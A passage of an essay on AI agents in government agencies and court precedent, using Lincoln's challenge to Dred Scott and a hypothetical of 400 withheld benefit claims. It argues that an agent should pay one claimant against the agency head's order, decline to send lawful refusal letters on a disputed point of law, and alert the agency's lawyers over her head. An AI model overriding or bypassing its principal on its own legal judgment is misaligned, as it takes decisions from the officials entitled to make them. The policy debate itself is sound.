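Lincoln's right to act on his own reading of the Constitution came from voters. He told them what he would do about *Dred Scott* during his 1858 Senate race, which he lost. Two years later he won the presidency with the same policy, and voters could have removed him in 1864. Voters don't elect an AI agent and can't remove it, it swears no oath, and a judge can't jail it. Its reading of the law depends on how a private company trained it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate guide for AI than values its developers have chosen. That advantage would shrink if an agent could set aside the courts' reading and act on one that came from its developer's training.

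A defender of such agents could answer that most civil servants are also unelected. But civil servants who think a precedent is wrong normally refer the question to a superior, as the Treasury did in 1862, rather than act against the precedent on their own authority.

Scale makes the problem worse. Officials who disagree with a court usually do so in different ways, and judges can compare the results. If many agencies used the same model, they would all adopt the same reading, and a software update might change it for all of them overnight. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the general worry that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people, and that conduct which is harmless from one person can do damage when very capable AI systems repeat it at great speed. But agents that followed every precedent automatically would spread the courts' errors just as uniformly. The argument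 from scale therefore supports having a person review a reading before it is applied to many decisions.

An executive could also exploit an AI's freedom to dispute a court's reasoning. An official who wants to ignore a ruling can always say that she respects the judgment but thinks the reasoning is mistaken, which sounds respectable because Lincoln said the same. Anthropic suggests that Claude treat its responses as policies by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. Among 1,000 officials who think a court has misread the Constitution, some are in Lincoln's position and some are in Faubus's, and an AI usually cannot tell from the instruction alone which kind of official sent it.

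In the past, such an official needed staff to carry out her policy, and some of them could object or resign. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI will remove this check, and so does Anthropic. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that abuses of power have always required, and to refuse to help when the abuse is clear.

These objections are strong against an AI that acts on its own view of a precedent. They are much weaker against an AI that says what it thinks of a ruling and leaves the decision to others, since nobody loses a benefit or a licence because a model criticised an opinion. Alexander and Schauer drew the same line between speech and action for senators. As a candidate for the Senate, Lincoln had a good reply that an AI agent lacks, because voters could give him a power to use against the decision.

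### The 400 claims

At the benefits agency, the AI agent should pay Keane even if the head tells it not to. It should consider separately anyone among the 400 whom a court order protects or whose claim depends on other grounds. It should tell the head how likely the rest are to win if they sue. If each is owed as much as Keane, up to $2.4 million is at stake. It can also tell her whether it finds her reading of the statute or the court's more convincing, and why.

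The agent's next step depends mainly on which court ruled and whether the agency is still contesting the point. If a single trial judge decided Keane's case and the agency has appealed, no binding precedent contradicts the head's reading, and she has the authority to keep applying it while a higher court considers it. The agent can then follow her instruction if a responsible official signs the decision and each letter gives the true reason, mentions that a court has rejected it, and explains how and by when to challenge the refusal. It should recommend postponing the claims instead of refusing them, because a claimant who misses the deadline to challenge a refusal may get nothing even if the agency later loses its appeal.

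Suppose that the appeals court for the region has rejected the agency's reading, and the agency has stopped trying to persuade that court or take the question to the Supreme Court. Claimants who reached the appeals court would almost certainly win, and the policy saves money only because most of them will not get there. Lincoln's defence of acting against a precedent does not apply here, because he wanted a contest that might reverse the ruling and the agency is avoiding one. The agent should decline to send the refusals and return the files to the head with its reasons. It should not pay the 400 either, since no order requires it and the money is not the agent's to spend.

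The head can still have her staff send the letters. Nonacquiescence is not clearly illegal, and an agent that blocked it altogether would be overruling an official on a disputed point of law. A designer who gave more weight to her authority could reasonably have the agent send honest letters in this case too. But declining burdens the agency little, makes a named official responsible for each refusal, and gives her staff a chance to object. Returning the files leaves 400 people waiting for money they are probably owed, so the agent should also alert the agency's lawyers and keep the claims open.

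If the head tells the agent to leave Keane's case out of the letters, or to write that the law clearly supports the agency, the agent should refuse, no matter which court ruled. The claimants are unlikely to sue if the agency hides that someone in their position has already won.
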